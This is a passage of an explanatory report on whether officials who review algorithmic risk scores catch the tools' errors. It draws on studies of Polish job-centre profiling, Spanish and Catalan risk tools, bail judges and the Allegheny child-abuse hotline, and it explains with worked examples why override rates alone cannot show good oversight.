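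The staff knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more eager to show independent judgement. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the staff censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives. The recordings also come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool. Allegheny workers, who had used their own county's tool for about five years, believed they disagreed with it less than they once had.

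### Why disagreement is not error detection

Suppose a team's first decision and the score each point to the right choice in 70 of 100 reports, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 49 reports (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong in nine (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree in 58 and conflict in 42. Each will be right in 21 of the conflicts. A team that never changes its mind will reject 21 misleading scores, which looks like catching errors, but it will also reject 21 scores that would have corrected its own mistakes. It will still be right in 70 reports, the same number as without the tool.

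In this invented example, the team and the score agree on 58 reports and are right in 49 of them, or about 84%, so staff have some reason to feel reassured by agreement. But when the score conflicts with their decision, the chance that they are right falls from 70% to 50%. The Douglas County teams were reassured when the score agreed with them but did not become less confident when it disagreed. In practice, agreement is also weaker evidence than in this example, because the team and the model both use the family's history and can make the same mistake.

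To detect an error, staff need a specific reason to think a particular score is wrong. One Allegheny call screener had such a reason when a score seemed high mainly because the model had included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another Allegheny worker saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, which was good evidence of a fault even if the worker had no opinion about the family.

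Douglas County's tool could also make errors that a careful team might notice. The software linked people to their records only if their names, birth dates and Social Security numbers matched exactly, so a missing birth date could exclude a person's history and produce a misleading score. The county later added matching rules that the developers recommended, and automated checks looked for unusual changes in the data. But those checks used averages over 100 days, so they would not find one family's missing records. A team could find them by comparing the score with the history it had just read. When one team got a score of 1, which was lower than it expected, staff suggested that "there's probably no history". That was plausible, but they could have checked the family's file.

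Sometimes a worker discovers an error by following the tool. One of Snow's interviewees visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high-risk, and learned that the child had died. A worker who ignored the flag would have disagreed with the tool without discovering the error.

Later outcomes suggest that dismissing high scores carries a risk. Before the tool existed, Douglas County staff declined to investigate some children who would have scored 20, and 27% of these children were reported again and placed outside the home within two years. Of the children who would have scored 1 and whom staff did investigate, only 0.3% were placed. The scores were clearly informative, but this does not prove that the original decisions were wrong, since the first report might have been false or too minor to justify an investigation.

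Removal is also an imperfect test because the screening decision can affect it. One Allegheny worker pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely. Cheng and colleagues add that workers are trying to protect children from immediate harm, while the tool predicts events over two years. A worker's judgment can therefore differ from the score even when both are accurate. Scores that the software miscalculated allow a more direct test of whether workers catch errors, and Allegheny's records include some from the tool's first year and a half.

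## What override counts can and cannot show

An agency can count recorded overrides without finding out whether any of them were right, so the override rate is easy to offer as evidence about human oversight. ICE treated frequent overrides as a reason to change its tool, while critics of Spanish police software treat rare ones as a sign that officers have stopped deciding. Staff at Polish job centres hardly ever overrode their software, and researchers have looked closely at why.

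### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The software scored each of 24 answers from 0 to 8, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. Eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, report that a total above 22 points put someone in the second profile and above 59 in the third.

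People in the first profile could mainly use the job placement service. Those in the second had access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in the third profile, who made up about a third of the unemployed, could not use most programmes, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

Counsellors could change the profile that the software assigned. Drawing on ministry figures, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is about 1.4. An official could defend the system by citing the share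 of counsellors who had overruled the software, while a critic could cite the small share of profiles they changed.

The low rate did not mean that staff valued the tool. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% said in an official evaluation that it was useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* that the tool's data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. The government stopped using the tool in 2019, a year after the country's constitutional court ruled against the law behind it.

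### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Most earlier research attributed such overreliance to the limits of human thinking. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that the setting matters too, and sorts the causes into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish studies contain evidence that fits each group.

The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers. The override was therefore a way to guard against claimants who might lie, as much as a way to correct the software. Some recorded overrides may reflect a counsellor's distrust of the claimant rather than of the score. Counsellors also had to type a justification for each change, and the ministry could inspect these justifications.

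Counsellors had little time to write that justification. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews. Nationally, 69% of interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. If writing a justification takes two minutes, an override lengthens a four-minute interview to six, while accepting the profile adds no time. A counsellor who has no faith in the tool therefore still has a reason to accept its output, and in the override count that looks the same as deference.

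Some counsellors also benefited from leaving people in the third profile, whom they might see only twice a year. One called this "a big plus", because it left her more time for people she could help. Moving someone out of that profile would have added to her work.

Professionalism might include how counsellors saw their role. GISWatch reports that many treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found that counsellors approached responsibility for the decision differently.

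The software directly discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. When they went to make a change, it warned them that it recorded all such changes. It also offered a fixed list of 22 obstacles to finding work, which left out homelessness and criminal records, although clients kept mentioning both. One counsellor recorded homelessness as "too much competition" when the main problem was the lack of an address.

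Counsellors could also steer the profile through the answers they ticked, much as Virginia's pretrial officers did, and the 0.58% does not include these cases because no override was recorded. Suppose a client has 55 points from the other questions and gives a vague reply when asked about the chances of finding work. The counsellor can record that the client expects the job centre to find a job, which adds seven points and moves the client into the third profile, or that the client only needs support, which adds none and keeps the client in the second. The client could not see which answer the counsellor had chosen. At one office, staff described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated score.

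### Spanish police and Catalan prisons

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the police choose protective measures to match, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the level by hand, and cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

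Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same 95% figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but the figure doesn't prove it, because officers who examined every case carefully and disagreed with one result in 20 would also keep 95% of them. AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise the risk level but doesn't say whether they can lower it. If they can't, the statistics will count an officer who thinks a level is too high as agreeing with it.

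Override counts also do not distinguish acceptances that may have been disastrous from any others. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how the software rated Lobna Hemid as low-risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband, released the next day, killed her seven weeks later. The killing does not establish that the software had miscalculated, since a low risk is not zero, but an agency would want to know whether anyone had checked the rating in such a case.

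VioGén still had 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). In October, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That percentage is as hard to interpret as an override rate, because most cases may really be less dangerous or the software may be missing dangerous ones.

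Better evidence may become available. Sánchez (2026), in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, reported in November that Spain's transparency council had given the interior ministry ten days to disclose technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén 2. In December, Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported that the ministry had analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and was preparing a new assessment protocol for the next government to introduce. The 95% figure is 12 years old and may not describe how officers use the current system.

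Catalonia's prisons have used another tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It combines 43 factors to estimate the risk that a prisoner will commit a violent offence if temporarily released, and is supposed only to inform the recommendation. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense* says that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases, but gives no override rate.

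Accepting most of RisCanvi's results would mean accepting many false alarms. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites official figures from 2014 that put the tool's sensitivity at 77% and its specificity at 57%. By the standard definitions of these terms, the tool had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended and 43% of those who did not. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both misdescribe the figures. AlgorithmWatch says that 77% of the prisoners with a medium or high rating reoffended, and Eticas says that 42.7% of the same group did not, but those shares would add up to about 120%.

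Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, gives a more favourable account. His research found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials who would have been harsher on their own accept most of its results, the tool is probably changing decisions, but the acceptance rate does not show whether it is improving them.

An override rate also would not show how often staff failed to use the tool at all. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not carried one out or had let it expire after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a more accurate algorithm cannot help with prisoners whom staff have not assessed.

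### How the same rate can hide opposite results

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no decision for which there is a right answer, and gets a share *e* of cases wrong. An official overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

In the second formula, e(1 − h) is the tool's errors that the official missed, and (1 − e)f is the errors that the official added. The official reduces the error rate only if the errors they corrected, eh, are greater than the errors they added, (1 − e)f.

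Suppose a tool gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong (e = 0.10). A careless official overrides 50% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, while a careful official overrides 95% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| | Careless official (h = 0.50, f = 0.10) | Careful official (h = 0.95, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 90 | 45 |
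| Override rate | 14% | 14% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 140 | 50 |
| Final error rate | 14% | 5% |

The tool alone would have made 100 errors. The careless official and the careful official both have an override rate of 14%, but the careless one adds 40 errors and the careful one removes 50.

The careless official does harm despite being five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the official has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output to improve on the tool. If the tool were wrong in 2% of cases, the official would have to be more than 49 times as likely. An official who improved on a poor tool's results could therefore worsen a better tool's results while overriding right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before.

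These formulas weight both kinds of mistake equally, which may be the wrong standard. Suppose leaving a woman in danger without protection is ten times as bad as protecting someone who did not need it. A police officer who raises risk levels then does more good than harm if more than one in 11 of those decisions is right, even if most are wrong.

An override rate limits how much overrides can have changed the error rate. If the tool's error rate is 10% and the override rate is 14%, the final error rate could be between 4% and 24%. With an override rate of 0.58%, it must be between 9.42% and 10.58%. Poland's tool had three categories, so this calculation does not fit it exactly, but the recorded changes could not have corrected more than 0.58% of profiles. Any claim that Polish counsellors corrected many of the tool's errors would have to rely on changes that the system did not count as overrides.

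### What an agency would have to record

A low override rate may mean that the tool's outputs seldom need correcting. It may also mean that officials defer to the tool, fear blame for departing from it, lack the time to write a justification, or have already adjusted the inputs. Several of these can be true in the same office, as they were in Poland. An agency that misjudges the cause may choose a useless remedy, such as training counsellors to think critically when they lack time.

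To tell the explanations apart, an agency would need records such as these:

| Possible reason for a low rate | What the agency would have to record | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | Decisions by independent reviewers who have not seen the output, for samples of accepted and overridden cases | Reviewers rarely disagree with the outputs that officials accepted |
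| Officials defer | The official's own decision before seeing the output, any later change, and the time spent on the file | Officials often switch to the output without rereading the file, even when reviewers find the output wrong |
| Officials fear blame | Every query or reprimand from a manager, after acceptances as well as overrides | Officials override less in offices where managers question overrides more |
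| Justifications take too long | The time each justification takes, the official's workload, and overrides that officials start but abandon | Officials give up at the justification screen, or override less on busy days |
| Officials have adjusted the inputs | Every version of each answer, with the time and the resulting output | Officials change answers after seeing an output, or scores bunch just above or below a cut-off |

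These patterns are only clues. Offices with strict managers may also have different clients, for example, and a log of changed answers would not show whether a Polish counsellor picked a convenient answer the first time. To find that out, the agency would have to observe or record some of the interviews.

The reviewers' decisions are the most valuable of these records, because they allow the agency to estimate *e*, *h* and *f*. In the invented example, reviewers would find that the tool had been wrong in 36% of the careless official's overridden cases and 5.8% of the accepted ones. For the careful official, the figures would be 68% and 0.6%. The agency should sample overridden and accepted cases separately, because at Poland's override rate a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about six overrides, too few to judge.

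Reviewers can be wrong too, and they may share the official's assumptions. Where possible, the agency should also check what happened to the people concerned.

Keeping more records could also change how officials behave. The Polish system's warning that it registered every change probably helped keep the override rate low, so an agency that monitors overrides more closely may have fewer of them to study. The agency could reduce this effect by asking for written reasons in a random share of all cases, not only after overrides, so that officials couldn't avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the tool.

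## Court and hotline records: whether overrides correct errors

Court records make it hard to tell whether judges' overrides correct an algorithm's errors, because they can't show whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date if released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky case from August 2018 in which a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man charged with drug, gun and traffic offences. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released.

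Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80. They agree on releasing 70, of whom nine fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. Of the ten others the judge releases, three fail, so the judge's failure rate is 12 in 80, or 15%. The algorithm would instead have released ten defendants whom the judge detained. If none of those ten would have failed, the algorithm's rate would be 9 in 80, or about 11%. If all ten would have failed, it would be 19 in 80, or about 24%. The records would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from them whether the judge did worse than the algorithm or much better.

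### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem by using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court ran day and night with a rota of judges, so chance largely determined which judge saw each of the defendants arrested at the same time. Differences between the judges' results therefore came mostly from the judges, not their defendants.

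The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cut-off, and compare the judges who handled them. Suppose one judge released 80% of this group and 12% of those released failed, while another released 90% and 13% failed. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% suggests that 14% would fail if the court released the whole group. The real calculation fits a line through the results of all the judges.
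2. Repeat this for other cut-offs. An algorithm that makes the decisions alone releases everyone up to its cut-off, so these estimates give its failure rate at each release rate.
3. Subtract the algorithm's failure rate from each judge's, using the algorithm's rate at that judge's own release rate. A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

Comparing decisions at the same release rate separates skill at prediction from leniency. A lenient judge may override many detention recommendations while agreeing with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest. That judge is no worse at predicting risk but prefers a different cut-off for detention.

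Extending the line is the weak point, because no judge released everyone. Without that step, the researchers could assume only that between none and all of the detained defendants would have failed, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores, so the line did not have to extend far for those defendants. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and the main result hardly changed.

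### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half.

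About 15.9% of the defendants whom the judges released failed, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% would have failed if the court had released everyone. Although the failure rate would have been lower, the number of failures would have been higher. The judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, which produced about 132 failures (830 × 0.159), while releasing all 1,000 would have produced about 147. Releasing everyone would have kept 170 more people out of jail but led to about 15 more failures, and legislators would disagree about whether to accept that trade.

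The difference in seriousness between a missed court date and a violent crime does not explain much of the result. When the researchers weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse. Most judges also did worse within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. However, new arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where police patrol.

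### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges largely persisted across their cases. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a failure rate one point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the second half was about 0.7 points above it. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10% with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, here called the weaker judges, with the rest, here called the stronger judges.

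Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Experience, gender, race and political party did not distinguish the groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges, but this was the only clear link among eight characteristics and could be due to chance.

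The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were more lenient than the stronger judges when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict failure. In a survey of 28 judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

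Weaker judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After they handled a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Angelova and colleagues interpret the weaker judges' response as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event.

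Stronger judges set money bail less often and imposed supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If supervision or treatment helped people return to court, a judge who ordered it would have a lower failure rate without being any better at predicting who would fail.

### Why a recommendation can matter more than a score

Judges can change their decisions without learning anything new about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that didn't alter the risk score. Pretrial officers presented each case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases, but before the law, judges had decided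 against money bail in only 32% of all cases.

Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who now had a recommendation for leniency, with those just above it, who had none. After the law, those below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges respond differently to the words "moderate" and "high". The recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

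The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. Albright analysed decisions near the boundary between low and moderate risk and estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% could reduce the effect of the recommendation to 4.6 points, or about 30%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, so new information is unlikely to explain the change.

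Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made it less costly for a judge to be wrong. In the model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of failure × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of failing if released, and the blame would be a loss of 10 units to the judge. Money bail would have a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would be a loss of 3 units to the judge. The judge sets money bail because its expected loss is 1.5 units, compared with 2 for release. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and the loss from blame falls to 7 units, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses release, even though the judge's prediction about the defendant hasn't changed.

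The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have felt obliged to follow a recommendation in a statute, even if nobody would blame them for ignoring it. Albright mentions losing a future election as a possible consequence of departing from a recommendation, but offers anecdotes about public criticism and does not compare judges who were close to an election with those who were not. The judges Esthappan interviewed also described political pressure. Fear of voters is therefore a plausible reason for following a recommendation, but the Kentucky records do not isolate its effect.

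The same fear may also explain how the weaker judges reacted to alarming cases. Albright suggests that a shocking crime may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. A judge who then detains more people may be making the same predictions as before but have more to lose from a mistake.

Albright's data end in June 2013. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the law's effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The blame explanation doesn't easily account for this, because the recommendation should have kept protecting judges for as long as it was in force. Perhaps judges came to doubt the protection, or stopped paying attention to the recommendation once it was no longer new.

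*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found a similar decline in Virginia, where sentencing judges initially responded to risk scores but used them less over time. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk. Many of these departures may have been mistaken as predictions but still right as sentences, because judges have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment. At the bail hearings Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let judges consider only the risk of failure, so judges who predicted that risk less accurately also made worse decisions.

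### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

The best evidence for human oversight comes from a software fault in Allegheny County. For each report to the child abuse hotline, the county's tool estimated every child's risk of a new report and of removal from home. It showed the call worker only the highest score, from 1 to 20. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also showed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool calculated a score as if those events had never happened.

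In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones. Most of the errors in the displayed scores were small. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated in this range, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

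The three researchers reanalysed the records in 2022, again under the title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and acknowledged that the fault had not occurred at random. After controlling for the type of allegation, the month and the worker, they found that families whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of an investigation than correctly scored families with the same recalculated score. The underscored families were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened, so they were probably at greater risk than even the recalculated score suggested.

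This was a good result for the families, but it does not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score and relied only on the call and the family's file would also have investigated many of these reports, and would appear in the records to have corrected the tool.

The workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Before its launch, they investigated 65% of the reports that would have had a flag if the tool had worked properly, and 61% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 77% and 49%. But when a report should have had a flag, workers were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared. The researchers suggest that the tool's arrival may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, workers could have learned from the tool what to look for and then found it in the file even when the score was wrong. The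 records are strong evidence that workers did not depend on the displayed score, but weaker evidence that they recognised when it was wrong.

Flags appeared by mistake less often, on only 41 reports. Workers investigated 57% of these reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that they resisted some of the false flags. But the 2022 analysis found signs that a false flag made an investigation more likely than for similar reports without a flag, and that these investigations less often led to services. Both can be true if workers discounted false flags without ignoring them completely, but 41 reports are too few to be sure of either effect.

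### Whether workers narrowed racial gaps

Allegheny's records also let researchers compare how the workers and the tool treated Black and white children. Cheng and colleagues had reported that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the tool alone.

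| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. It would have been much larger if the tool had made the decisions alone, but the county never allowed that. It is therefore more accurate to say that workers kept the tool from widening the gap than that they narrowed it.

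The tool alone would also have investigated more children overall, which could explain some of the difference. The 2022 reanalysis of the fault avoided this problem by assuming the same total number of investigations. Counting reports instead of children, it found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and nine for the workers using it. It found no sign that workers followed the score more readily for one racial group than for another, and the smaller gap came from the other information they considered.

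It is unclear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. The original analysis put the tool's accuracy at 51.0% and the workers' at 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. Both analyses also measured accuracy by later removals, which an investigation can make more likely.

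### The case for routine deference

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper by Wu, reports less encouraging results from child welfare agencies. It uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties before and after they adopted screening tools. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%. Investigations took 7.36 days longer on average, and the number of investigations did not rise. Wu argues that workers under time pressure default to the tool's recommendation and spend their effort checking outputs and handling exceptions instead of analysing cases.

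The decline occurred only among reports from professionals, which are usually the most likely to be confirmed. Wu takes this as a sign that the tools lead agencies to misclassify good reports. The declines were similar for white and non-white families, so if deference was the cause, it did not create a new racial disparity.

The records show the outcomes of investigations but not how workers used the scores. Workers may have deferred to the scores, but the figures could also be explained by the tools directing investigators to families with long histories whose latest report was hard to confirm. In that case, a worker could have considered a score carefully and still ordered an investigation that confirmed nothing.

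Allegheny's figures also point the other way. The share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 14% before the tool to 17% afterwards, and the share that led the county to reopen an existing case rose from 11% to 16%. Confirming maltreatment and offering services are different outcomes, so these figures do not refute Wu's. But they make it hard to assume that workers at every agency with a screening tool come to defer to it.

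### Why the hotline and the bail court differed

The contrast comes partly from the kind of error. Allegheny's software had lost information that workers could still find in the file. The bail algorithm was working normally, so judges could improve on it only by predicting behaviour better than a statistical model. Someone who is good at spotting a missing history may still be poor at forecasting who will return to court. The studies also used different measures. The hotline researchers focused on how workers treated miscalculated scores, while the bail researchers compared each judge's overall results with the algorithm's.

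The two workplaces also differed in ways that could affect how well people oversee a tool:

| Condition | The bail court | The Allegheny hotline | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing | Workers had the caller's account and the full records | Some support from comparing bail judges; untested at the hotline |
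| Time | Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes | Workers had time to inspect the records, according to the researchers | Untested in either place, though other research links time pressure to overreliance |
| Feedback | A defendant arrested again usually came before a different judge | Investigations had results, but the researchers did not examine whether call workers learned of them | Conjecture |
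| Review by others | One judge decided | A supervisor had to approve closing a flagged report | Conjecture; the false flags hint that this rule may encourage deference |
| Experience without the tool | The court had used risk scores since the mid-2000s | Many workers had learned the job before the tool arrived | Conjecture |

Independent information has the most support, but it does not help everyone. Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated stronger and weaker judges using only the facts available to the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they benefited from information the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Giving officials more information could therefore make some of them less accurate unless they also learn which facts are relevant. Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback about released defendants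 who failed, but did not test it.

Experience of working without the tool could matter more as time passes. The Allegheny workers knew how to read raw records because they had relied on them alone before the tool was launched. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova ask whether workers hired since then would cope as well with a similar fault. The study's data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the launch, when many workers still had that earlier experience.

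## Randomised trials in agencies and laboratories

Allegheny County's call workers changed their decisions after the tool's launch, but something else that happened that year could have been the cause. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning the tool to cases at random. The cases with and without the tool should then differ only by chance and by the tool's effects. Trials in agencies use real cases, where a bad decision can hurt someone, while laboratory experiments use invented or past cases, so researchers can show people a bad recommendation and see who accepts it.

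### A bail trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first court appearance. As in New Jersey, a local formula turned the tool's scores into a recommendation. The judge could impose cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the tool.

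The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the judge did not ignore it completely.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers counted two kinds of error. A missed arrest is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in it. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group:

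- Without the tool, the judge gives 700 signature bonds. Of these defendants, 560 stay out of trouble and 140 are arrested.
- With the tool, the judge gives 680 signature bonds. Of these defendants, 550 stay out of trouble and 130 are arrested.

The number of defendants who would stay out of trouble if everyone received a signature bond, N, is unknown but should be about the same in both groups. Unnecessary bail therefore rises by ten cases with the tool, from N − 560 to N − 550, whatever the value of N. Missed arrests fall by ten, so the total number of errors does not change.

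The real result was similar. The tool made no significant difference to missed arrests, unnecessary bail or the two combined.

No defendant had a decision made by the tool alone, but the researchers could still estimate how it would have performed. When the tool recommended bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show how the defendant behaved. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed bail, no one knows how the defendant would have behaved without bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. Even allowing for this range, the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge.

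Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how much each error matters. The judge clearly did better if a case of unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. At lower ratios, including equal weight, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the tool did not clearly beat the judge at any of them. They describe the tool's decisions as less accurate than the judge's, which is well supported for unnecessary bail but not for total errors across all defendants.

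They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, which would have imposed too much bail as well. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so the result is little evidence of what they could do. The bail results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

### How a tool can beat most judges and lose to this one

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the bail judges in their city did worse than an algorithm. The Wisconsin result seems to contradict this, but both could be right. In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested if released, and the tool is slightly better than the judge at picking them out:

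| Who decides | Released | Missed arrests | Unnecessary bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 80 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| The tool, releasing as many as the judge | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The tool, with a stricter cut-off | 60 | 6 | 26 | 32 |

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, as in the table's middle row. The Wisconsin researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's, as in the bottom row. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than the judge and still make worse recommendations if someone sets its cut-off too low.

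Weighting the errors differently can reverse the result again. If a missed arrest is five times as bad as unnecessary bail, the judge's weighted errors add up to 72 (12 × 5 + 12) and the strict tool's to 56 (6 × 5 + 26). Legislators have to choose the weighting, because no trial can show how many unnecessary nights in jail are worth one prevented crime.

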